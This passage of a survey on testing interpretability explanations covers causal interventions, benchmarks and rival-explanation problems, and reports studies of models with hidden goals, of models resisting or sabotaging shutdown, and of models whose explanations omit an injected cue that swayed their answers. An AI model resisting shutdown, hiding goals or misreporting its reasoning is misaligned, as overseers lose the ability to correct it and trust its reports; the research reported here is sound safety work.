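A guess about the goal could easily have been wrong, and Marks's group knew the answer. But the fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two mattered. Google DeepMind points out that a small fraction of the data was obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". It doubts that such a search would work on a model that acquired a hidden goal another way, but it still considers the game a valuable source of insight into how to find such goals.

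A team that found the goal by searching the data learned something true and important about the model without examining its activations. Success in the game is therefore good evidence that a team knows the model's goal, but weaker evidence that it knows how the model pursues that goal.

### Explaining shutdown resistance from the outside

A Google DeepMind team stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from resisting shutdown by clarifying the prompt, without looking at the model's internals. The team's paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, adapts an experiment by Palisade Research, which had reported models sabotaging their own shutdown. Partway through a series of maths problems, Gemini was told that asking for the next one would shut it down. The team counted any response other than immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, even if the model only looked around the file system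 first.

| Condition | Compliance in 1,000 runs |
| --- | --- |
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Told to shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

In the second condition, whenever Gemini failed to comply, its chain of thought mentioned the need to finish the maths task or save its progress, so the team suspected confusion about priorities. If Gemini had a strong drive to preserve itself, the threat of replacement should have brought the resistance back, and some resistance should have remained when shutdown came after the task. Neither happened. The clarified prompt also worked on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, which is some evidence that the team had not just tailored it to Gemini.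 But the new prompt also included an instruction to keep asking for problems, added because Gemini had sometimes stopped without doing so, and that instruction may account for part of the rise from 84% to 100%.

Other results fit the explanation less well. Palisade's clarified prompts reduced resistance in most models but didn't eliminate it, and Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), which covers thirteen models and over 100,000 trials, found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their instructions. Google DeepMind thinks Palisade's results support its view that models are very sensitive to wording. But that claim is weaker than the original explanation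 because almost any effect of a clearer prompt would fit it.

A commenter on the study proposed that models do recognise that avoiding shutdown would help them finish their task, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. This rival explanation predicts the same results in all five conditions. One of the researchers replied that such reasoning about a particular task was consistent with their own explanation, and that the results gave no reason to suppose the model also had a general drive to preserve itself.

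Google DeepMind classifies work like this as "black box interpretability", not mechanistic interpretability. The same explanation worked for models from two companies, which is a strength but also suggests that the explanation does not depend on the details of any one model's mechanism. The study still constrains mechanistic accounts, because anyone who claims to have found a self-preservation circuit in Gemini would have to explain why it had no effect when the prompt was clear.

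### Right predictions from a wrong account

An account of a model may pass demanding tests of behaviour and still be wrong about the model's internals. Del Giudice (2024) describes a "Prediction-Explanation Fallacy" in scientific uses of machine learning, where researchers treat a model built for prediction as an explanation without considering the trade-offs. Such models are often deliberately unrealistic to help prevent overfitting, so the same choice that improves their predictions can make them less accurate as descriptions.

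Predicting a neuron's activations is a stronger test than predicting the model's behaviour, but it still does not establish the neuron's role. When Huang and colleagues intervened on neurons chosen using GPT-4's labels, the effect on most tasks was about the same as for neurons chosen at random.

Eftekharizadeh's experiment shows how two accounts of a model's internals can make the same predictions about its behaviour. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give that answer. But when asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested attributed them to the expert at most 1.8% of the time.

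Perhaps the model invents a plausible explanation from the answer alone, without using the information about the expert. Or perhaps it uses that information but never mentions it. Either way, the explanation would leave out the expert, so a researcher who believed the wrong account could still predict nearly every explanation correctly. To find out which account is right, she would have to examine what happens inside the model while it writes.

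## Requiring explanations to hold under interventions not used to find them

Two explanations of a model can predict the same behaviour on every prompt but different effects from changing an activation, so researchers can compare them by intervening inside the model. However, many explanations are themselves found through interventions, and an explanation fitted to one set of interventions will tend to do well on that set even if it is wrong. A stricter test uses held-out interventions, which are changes to the model's internals that played no part in finding or fitting the explanation.

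### Swapping a value between two runs

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. One hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b at some location and then adds c. To test this, researchers run the network on (4, 5, 6), copy the activation at that location, and insert it into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the location holds S, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

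One swap like this proves little, because each number in the second input is exactly 3 larger than in the first. The output would also be 12 if the location held b + c. A less regular input, such as (4, 7, 2), separates the hypotheses:

| What the location holds | Output with (4, 5, 6) swapped in | Output with (4, 7, 2) swapped in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
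| b | 9 | 11 |
| c | 9 | 5 |
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| a + c | 12 | 8 |
| b + c | 12 | 10 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 13 |

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. Real networks rarely meet this standard exactly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy:

interchange accuracy = swaps that give the predicted output / all swaps tried

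If each number can be anything from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs to try.

A network can be right on every input and still fail some of these swaps. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that correctly decides whether two inputs are both true in all four possible cases. But when researchers treat two of its internal parts as each holding one input, 6 of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong output (81.25% accuracy).

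A score like that is hard to interpret. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, a, b and c, and tested several hypotheses at each layer. They could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, the hypothesis that the model adds a and b first was more accurate than the hypotheses with other orders, but still only partly accurate. They ask whether an account that passes 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading.

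A hypothesis can also score perfectly because it makes no claim about how the model adds. The hypothesis that the model goes straight from the inputs to the total, with no steps in between, scored 100% at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also measure how many inputs a hypothesis with some internal structure can cover. On a logic task, single hypotheses covered at most half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while a combination that used different algorithms for different inputs covered 75%. But they sorted the inputs by how the swaps turned out, so the 75% measures how well the combination fits those swaps, not how well it would predict new ones.

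### Learning where the variable is

These tests require researchers to know where in the network to look, and the variable may not sit in any particular neuron. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with another network that checks whether two inputs are both true. With true as 1 and false as 0, its two neurons compute:

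h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. If h₁ held the first input, copying it from a run on (true, true) into a run on (false, true) would change the answer to "true". But the sum after this swap is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Each neuron mixes both inputs. When researchers undo the mixing by rotating the activations 20 degrees and then make the swap, the answer changes to "true", as predicted.

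Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation automatically. Researchers choose a layer and a number of directions, k, then make many swaps along those directions. After each swap, they adjust the directions by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the prediction. The network's own weights stay fixed. The swap is:

h′ = h_base + Rᵀ(R·h_source − R·h_base)

Here the k rows of R are the learned directions. When k is 1, this is the single-direction patch that Makelov and colleagues studied.

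A search over learned directions can find structure that a search over neurons misses. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to take four objects, w, x, y and z, and decide whether the answer to "does w equal x?" is the same as the answer to "does y equal z?". They hypothesised that the network works out the two answers separately and then compares them. Interchange accuracy for this hypothesis was 100% with the learned directions and 73% with the best groups of neurons. A rival hypothesis, that the network stores the identity of the first object, did little better than chance.

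They also found directions in BERT that seemed to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", and these directions scored 100% too. But a second search within them found that they encoded the identity of the first word, with an accuracy of up to 98%. BERT had stored the two words separately and had not yet computed the relation between them. The directions had scored 100% even though the first description of what they encoded was wrong.

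Researchers who learn the location need to test it on held-out swaps, because the search optimises the same score that they then use as the test. The accuracies Geiger and colleagues report are for the swaps they trained on. The search can also adjust a very large number of values. With 256 directions in the activations that Pîslar and colleagues searched, R has over a million entries, although there were only 1,000 possible inputs.

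Geiger and colleagues tested this danger by running the search on an untrained network, which got the equality task right only half of the time. When the hidden layer was small, the search could not raise interchange accuracy. When the layer was far larger than the 16-number input, accuracy rose, even though the network had never learned to compare anything. Some of its many random directions happened to have the desired effect. (If researchers allow any function in place of a rotation, the test becomes trivial to pass.)

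Researchers have since applied alignment search to larger models, including Alpaca in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). Larger models have activations with more dimensions, which give the search more directions to choose from, so it is more important to test the resulting alignment on swaps that were not used in the search.

### Swapping everything that should not matter

An interchange test changes one variable and leaves the rest of the network alone, so an explanation can pass even if it omits parts the network needs. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) introduced a test that also covers those parts.

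In the adding network, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 8) both give S = 3. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output 6 on (1, 2, 3) when researchers replace the activation that holds S with the one from (2, 1, 8). The output should also stay the same when they replace the activation of any part the hypothesis leaves out with its value on a random input. Causal scrubbing makes all these replacements together, working backwards from the output, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

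An explanation predicts a particular new answer under an interchange test, but no change under causal scrubbing. Geiger et al. (2025) describe both methods, along with activation patching, sparse autoencoders and steering, in one mathematical framework.

A claim that every detail of every part matters passes causal scrubbing automatically, because it rules out all replacements. The method also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data.

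Redwood Research tried this approach on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. It scored explanations on a scale where 100% is the model's normal performance and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled. Two versions of an explanation involving three attention heads included details of how some of the heads worked, and they recovered 88% and 84% of performance. A version with all the details recovered 72%. More specific claims permit more replacements, so they have more chances to fail.

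Redwood also tested the standard two-head account of how a two-layer model continues A B C A B with C. On web text selected because this kind of copying was likely to help, the account recovered only 35% of performance. The researchers then revised it, for example by letting the later head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and by giving three earlier heads special treatment. The revised account recovered 86%, but they had revised it in response to scores on the same test, so this figure is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

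Partly because of these results, Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months later. One of the method's developers later wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and recommended judging methods by their performance on downstream tasks instead. Another researcher replied that the method had confirmed some accounts of toy models, including one of modular arithmetic. Part of the case for proxy tasks is therefore that explanations did poorly on stricter tests. But if they did poorly because they were wrong or incomplete, switching to an easier test does not improve them.

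### Five ways to hold out a test

Researchers can hold out more than particular input pairs. The table lists five kinds of held-out test, roughly from easiest to hardest, that a researcher could run after using alignment search to find S in the adding network.

| What is new | Example | What a pass rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Swap between triples of numbers that the search never used | The directions work only for the pairs used in the search |
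| Values of the variable | Find the directions using sums up to 12, then swap in sums from 13 to 18 | The directions work only for a list of familiar values |
| Combinations | Find S and c separately, then swap both in the same run | The locations of S and c interfere with each other |
| Kind of intervention | Block the path from S to the final addition and check that a and b no longer affect the output | The result depends on the swapping procedure |
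| Prompt format | Replace "1+2+3=" with "What is the sum of 1, 2 and 3?" | The location is specific to one template |

For the third test, researchers could take S from (4, 5, 6) and c from (7, 8, 9) and insert both into a run on (1, 2, 3). The output should be 9 + 9 = 18. If S and c share a direction, the second swap will partly overwrite the first, even if each swap works alone.

These tests check different things, so passing a later one doesn't guarantee passing an earlier one. A failure doesn't necessarily refute the original account. For example, the network might add numbers one way when they are separated by plus signs and another way when they appear in a sentence. The researcher would then have to limit the claim to the first format.

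For example, Lee and colleagues describe a refusal feature that researchers found using chat-formatted text, but that did not generalize to ordinary web text. This evidence might support a claim about refusal in chats, but it does not support one about how the model represents refusal in general.

A more distant test is to predict the effect of changes outside the network. Karvonen and colleagues did this in August 2026 with edits to prompts, and found that activation-reading tools did not improve the predictions. Their result applies to explanations that such tools produce automatically, so a carefully tested account of a single variable might do better.

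### A benchmark with a private test set

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), lets other researchers test their methods on held-out data. Its four main tasks are the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Researchers develop their methods on public data, then submit their results to a server that scores them on a private test set. For the Mary-and-John task, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data.

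One half of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. For each method, Mueller and colleagues built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and calculated the share of the model's behaviour that each circuit preserved:

f = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

A method's final score is the average distance between f and 1 across circuit sizes, so 0 is best. The best method overall used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, it scored 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits.

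But the result depended on how researchers ablated the connections when they searched for the circuit. With a simpler gradient method, circuits found by patching in activations from another input scored 0.03 on this task, compared with 0.28 for those found with average activations and 0.29 for those found with specially optimised values. Mueller and colleagues had expected such a difference, because the final test also patched in activations from another input. A circuit's score therefore depends partly on how closely the test resembles the search. The original Mary-and-John circuit had the same weakness.

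Miller and colleagues raised the problem in 2024. Mueller and colleagues cite them for the point that the choice of substitute input largely defines the task. For instance, if researchers replace one of the names with a random name, they test how the model prefers the right name to a random one, which may involve different parts of the model than choosing between Mary and John. Joshi and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that a circuit can pass its original test but be brittle on different data.

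Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task, and measured how well each method distinguished the circuit's connections from the others. Random guessing should score about 0.5. The best gradient method scored 0.81, while patching every connection individually scored 0.28. Yet on GPT-2 Small, individual patching had the best score for preserving behaviour (0.02, where lower is better). The two results are only roughly comparable, because the models differ and individual patching was so slow that the researchers gave it fewer examples. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a circuit which preserves behaviour must contain the right connections.

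The other half of the benchmark tests methods for finding variables. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that a model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer is option D in one question and the second option, labelled Q, in another. If researchers swap the position from the second question into the first, the model should answer B. If they swap in the letter instead, it should answer Q.

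The table gives interchange accuracy for Gemma 2, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The continent column comes from an additional task about cities. If researchers swap Tokyo's continent into a run on Paris, the model should output Asia as the continent of Paris but still output French as its language.

| Method | Answer position, simple questions | Answer position, science questions | Continent of a city | Carried digit in addition |
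| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distributed alignment search | 79% (96%) | 76% (88%) | 75% (84%) | 31% (37%) |
| Selected neurons | 56% (76%) | 63% (80%) | 63% (65%) | 33% (45%) |
| Selected SAE features | 48% (57%) | 54% (70%) | 64% (70%) | 32% (46%) |
| Whole activation | 43% (69%) | 43% (74%) | 48% (64%) | 30% (36%) |

Alignment search did best on most tasks, which is unsurprising because it was the only method that learned its directions from the hypothesis under test. SAE features were generally no better than neurons. This is evidence that SAEs do not divide activations into the variables a model computes with, at least for the variables tested.

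Researchers could not find the carried digit in Gemma 2 with any of the methods. When the model adds 17 and 25, replacing the carried 1 with the 0 from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. This rarely worked, and Mueller and colleagues describe the results as no better than chance. Yet Gemma 2 gets 74% of the additions right, and a researcher who looked only at its answers would have no reason to doubt that it carries digits as people do. The model may add without using a carried digit, or it may store the digit in a form that these methods can't detect.

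The private test set protects well against fitting a method to particular examples. But it mainly covers the easier kinds of held-out test, because the final swaps are the same kind as those used to find the variables.

### Activations that never occur naturally

One objection to all these tests is that interventions can put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. In the adding network, swapping S from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) may leave traces of a = 1 and b = 2 elsewhere in the activation, next to a sum of 9. Later layers might respond to this mismatch and give a wrong answer even if the researchers found S correctly. They might also give the right answer through a normally dormant path, as in Makelov and colleagues' experiments.

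*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that alignment search sets aside part of the activation for activity that has no effect on behaviour. A swap leaves that part unchanged from the original run, so it may no longer match the variable the researchers inserted.

Defenders of swapping reply that it is less disruptive than setting a component to zero or adding noise, which may give the component a value it never has. A swapped component takes a value it really has on some input. Redwood adds that researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that it carries no relevant information about the input, not that the network would work without it. Replacing its activation with the one from a random input tests whether it carries such information, because the swap removes the information but keeps the usual range of values.

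This reply works better for a single component than for a combination. Under Redwood's most detailed account of the bracket model, one run could mix activations from up to 51 inputs. Redwood notes that such unnatural combinations can make a wrong account score better, because the sum of independently chosen activations can vary less than usual.

Researchers can sometimes check whether the swap has produced a strange state that explains the result. The input (4, 5, 3) naturally gives S = 9 and c = 3, so they can compare the later layers' activations on that input with their activations after the swap. If the activations are similar, the swap probably hasn't produced such a state. If only the outputs agree, the network may have reached the right answer by an unusual route. This matters for understanding how the network normally adds, but not much for controlling its output.

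### Parts that make up for each other

The other common objection is that a network may compensate for an ablation. Suppose head A normally adds 4 points to the score for "Mary" and head B adds 1, but B adds 4 when A is ablated. Ablating either head alone lowers the total from 5 to 4, so each seems to contribute 1 point, but ablating both lowers the total by 5.

Methods that estimate each connection's effect separately can miss this compensation. Mueller and colleagues suggest it as one reason patching every connection individually was not always the best way to find a circuit. But a method that considers many connections together was not the best either, so compensation is probably not the whole explanation.

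Ablation can also make an incomplete account look complete. Redwood describes a model that uses a rule of thumb and has other parts that suppress it when it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule is correct, those parts only make the model's answers worse. If researchers leave them out of their account and scramble them, performance on those inputs improves, which can hide other gaps in the account. The MIB score for circuits partly guards against this by penalising a circuit that exceeds the full model, treating f = 1.2 as being as far from 1 as f = 0.8.

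Interventions are still useful when other parts of a model compensate for damage. Researchers can ablate several parts together, or hold later parts at their normal values to measure a head's direct effect. They can also swap in a different value instead of removing the component. If inserting S = 9 changes the adding network's answer to exactly 12, and similar insertions give the predicted answer for many other pairs, compensation can't easily explain the results.

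A good account should also include the compensation, since the mechanism includes how the parts depend on one another. In the example with two heads, a researcher who understood the compensation could predict that ablating B would lower performance by 1 point in the intact model but by 4 points after ablating A. If she had based her account only on single ablations, the second prediction would be a held-out test of it.

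## When different explanations pass the same tests

A held-out intervention can expose a wrong explanation only if that explanation predicts the wrong result. If two incompatible explanations both predict the right result on every test researchers run, the tests give no reason to prefer either one.

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence distinguishes it from the alternatives. Otherwise the evidence supports only what Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that researchers can't tell apart with the tests they have. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. A new kind of test can therefore shrink the class.

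### Counting the rivals

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted rival explanations in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They treated two explanations as rivals if both covered the same behaviour at the same level of simplification but differed in the algorithm or in its location in the network. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, using two hidden layers of three neurons each.

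They first looked for circuits by running every possible subset of the network's neurons and connections as a network of its own, and 85 of these subsets got every answer right. Then they tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, which they could often do in more than one way. For example, if a neuron's activation is 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many inputs are true, a researcher can count it as "on" from 1 upwards, which makes it an OR gate, or only at 2, which makes it an AND gate. Requiring the gates to fit together from layer to layer still left an average of 536 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

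They also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and using interchange interventions to look for it in the network. They tried only two of the 56 ways they had listed to build XOR from simpler gates. Both passed every intervention, with a combined 159 different mappings onto the network's neurons.

An invented network shows how several circuits can pass. Suppose its output is:

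output = ½(p − q) + ½(r + s)

Here p is "a or b", q is "a and b", r is "a but not b", and s is "b but not a". The network answers "true" if its output is above ¼. When exactly one input is true, each half of the formula equals ½, and otherwise each half equals 0. A researcher who keeps only p and q, or only r and s, therefore gets every answer right but has found only part of the network. They could discover the other part by ablating each pair in the intact network.

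Some of the 85 circuits may be competing explanations only in this sense. Méloux and colleagues also counted every circuit that passed, even if it contained a smaller one that also passed. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss, because they held up under interventions and the count excluded redundant versions of the same mapping.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search for circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

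When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, after which there was no clear change. A language model is far larger than these networks, which suggests it would have more explanations, but it also has far more to do, which suggests fewer. As a step towards realistic data, they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that large language models might not have this problem, but say that anyone who believes so needs to show why.

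### Matching any algorithm to any network

Interchange tests depend on a map that specifies which part of an activation corresponds to which variable in the algorithm. In distributed alignment search, the map is a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows more complex maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task if the map can be any reversible function.

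The network that adds a, b and c shows the idea of the proof:

1. Each input gives the layer a different activation, so the activation identifies the input, much as a serial number would.
2. The map can therefore work like a lookup table. For the activation that (1, 2, 3) produces, the table lists S = a + b = 3 and c = 3.
3. Suppose a researcher swaps in S = 9. The map now has to turn "S = 9, c = 3" back into an activation, and it can choose one that makes the later layers output 12.
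4. Another table can do the same for an algorithm that adds b and c first. Both algorithms then pass every swap.

The theorem assumes that each layer preserves all the information about the input, that some activation at each layer can produce each possible output, and that the network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be numbered, as all finite texts can. With a map this flexible, a perfect score only shows that someone could build the table.

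Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. They used the Mary-and-John task and an algorithm with one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Their map was a neural network with up to eight layers. It achieved perfect interchange accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights. It also worked on trained models that were too small to have learned the task.

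These scores came from swaps that were not used to train the map, so holding out examples was not enough to reveal the problem. But accuracy was low on names that were absent from the training data. A learned map that works only for familiar names is much less impressive than the theorem's ideal table, and testing new values of a variable can expose this limitation.

Restricting the map to rotations and similar linear functions lets an algorithm fail the test. With a linear map, the score for the largest Pythia model tested rose during training roughly in line with the model's own performance, and was nearly perfect only at the end. In the smaller network that compares pairs of objects, linear maps scored much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with the more flexible maps.

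This restriction helps only if the network encodes the variable linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts are encoded in other ways. Researchers may miss those concepts if they allow only linear maps, but if they allow any map, they can find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a restriction between these extremes. Hewitt and Liang faced a similar problem with probes, which can learn a task by themselves if they are flexible enough. Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 mappings even though they assigned gates only to groups of neurons.

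### Disagreement about the units

Before researchers can propose an algorithm, they have to decide what to treat as a part of the model. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are supposed to find these parts, but SAEs trained on the same model can find different ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only their random initial weights. They then paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Only 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M, and 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B.

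Not all of the unmatched features were noise. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the other SAE had no similar feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activations, and that researchers shouldn't treat its features as a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

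*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) later found more agreement among 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE, though the study used a smaller dictionary and a looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable features often responded to fragments of words or punctuation, and removing them did little damage.

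The unstable features differed from one SAE to the next, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. Claims about that region are reproducible, but a claim about any one of these features may only reflect the random seed used in training.

Some researchers want to return to studying the model's own neurons, which doesn't require training a second network. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers abandoned neurons because they misread early evidence. It reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how many weak activations a researcher includes and what counts as "one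 thing". In one example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself" during training.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, measured what each neuron adds to the model's output, which the 90% figure does not measure. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model promoted the word "John" both when the text was about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it was about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A researcher who looked at what activates this neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs, while one who looked at its output would see a single job.

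Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs at a time in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model, its prediction loss rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron has a simple function, a person cannot follow an explanation that lists 286,000 of them.

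Practical tasks don't settle which kind of unit is right, because more than one kind can pass them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and that researchers can use them to trace circuits. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that steering a model through its neurons works about as well as trained methods do, and that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours.

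An advantage of neurons is that two researchers who study the same model will start with the same list, but they can still disagree about what the neurons do. For each circuit, Méloux and colleagues found 536 interpretations of the same neurons.

### What to do when the tests can't decide

Joshi and colleagues recommend claiming only what the evidence identifies. For unstable SAE features, this would mean making claims about the region they cover, not about any single feature. Researchers can also collect evidence that narrows the class of explanations. For instance, some versions of SAEs provably recover the concepts that vary in their training data, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, more of the same data won't separate them. This approach means giving up on finding the one true explanation, and the remaining class may be too broad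 to be useful. In the XOR network, the class included different algorithms.

*Interpretive Validity*, a page of the Mechanistic Validity framework, asks researchers to test at least one alternative circuit and one alternative interpretation, and to state how many circuits score about as well as the one they propose. It asks them to call the finding underdetermined if there is more than one. Nobody can count every circuit in a large model, so in practice researchers can report only the rivals they have found.

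Another possibility is to test whether two interpretations are equivalent without first working out what they are. In March 2026, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, proposed counting two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To test this for two models, they make variants of each by changing parts that don't belong to its circuit. They then check whether two variants of the same model resemble each other more closely than they resemble a variant of the other model. If the models share an interpretation, this should happen about half of the time, and if they don't, it should happen nearly always. With two comparisons in each of n rounds, s of which favour the variants of the same model, the score is:

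congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

In 10 rounds, for example, 10 out of 20 comparisons would give a score of 1, and 18 out of 20 would give 0.2.

Sun and Toneva tried this on models they had built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six methods sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Pairs of models that used the same method had high scores. Pairs that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined a sorting method with a counting method averaged 0.01. On the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

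The test could let researchers study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one, but it doesn't reveal what the shared interpretation is. It also requires them to know which parts lie outside the circuit, even though many circuits may pass. Finally, it measures resemblance with linear functions, so it depends on the kind of assumption that Sutter and colleagues question.

Researchers can break ties by choosing the simplest explanation, and some measure simplicity in bits. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Choosing by simplicity also means accepting that the tests didn't distinguish between the explanations. Simplicity can still be a good guide if training tends to produce simple mechanisms, but researchers would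 have to show that it does.

Finally, researchers can choose whichever explanation suits their purpose. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is good enough for prediction and control. They note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. Researchers who take this approach give up the claim that a successful explanation describes the actual mechanism, and the approach works only while the rival explanations agree about whatever the user needs to know. In the invented XOR network, the account based on p and q and the account based on r and s agree on every input. But if further training destroyed p, the first account predicts that the network would stop working, while the second correctly predicts that it would still get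 every answer right.

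## Measuring understanding by the length and strength of a proof

When several explanations pass the same tests, choosing the simplest doesn't show that it is right. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure that scores correctness and simplicity together. Researchers turn an explanation into a mathematical proof that the model reaches at least a certain accuracy. They then measure how much computation it takes to check the proof and how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy.

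Each proof consists of a program that takes the model's weights and returns a number, and a written argument that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of arithmetic needed to run the program, and doesn't include the time researchers spend finding the explanation.

Some proofs of a model's accuracy need no understanding of the model. Running it on every input gives its exact accuracy, and guaranteeing an accuracy of at least 0% takes no work. Jason Gross described the proofs in between in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), such as running the model on half of the inputs, which proves an accuracy of at least 50% if it gets them all right. An explanation has to give a better guarantee than this for the same amount of arithmetic.

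### Why a false explanation scores badly

A proof cannot assume that an explanation is correct. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) requires the program to return a valid guarantee for any explanation it receives. If the explanation is that an attention head ignores most of its input, and this is false, the program has to calculate how far the head departs from that description. The difference is large, so the guarantee is weak. If the researchers leave out this calculation, their argument is not a proof.

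An explanation also scores badly if it leaves out something important, because researchers have to assume the worst values the unexplained parts of the model could take, rather than ablating those parts.

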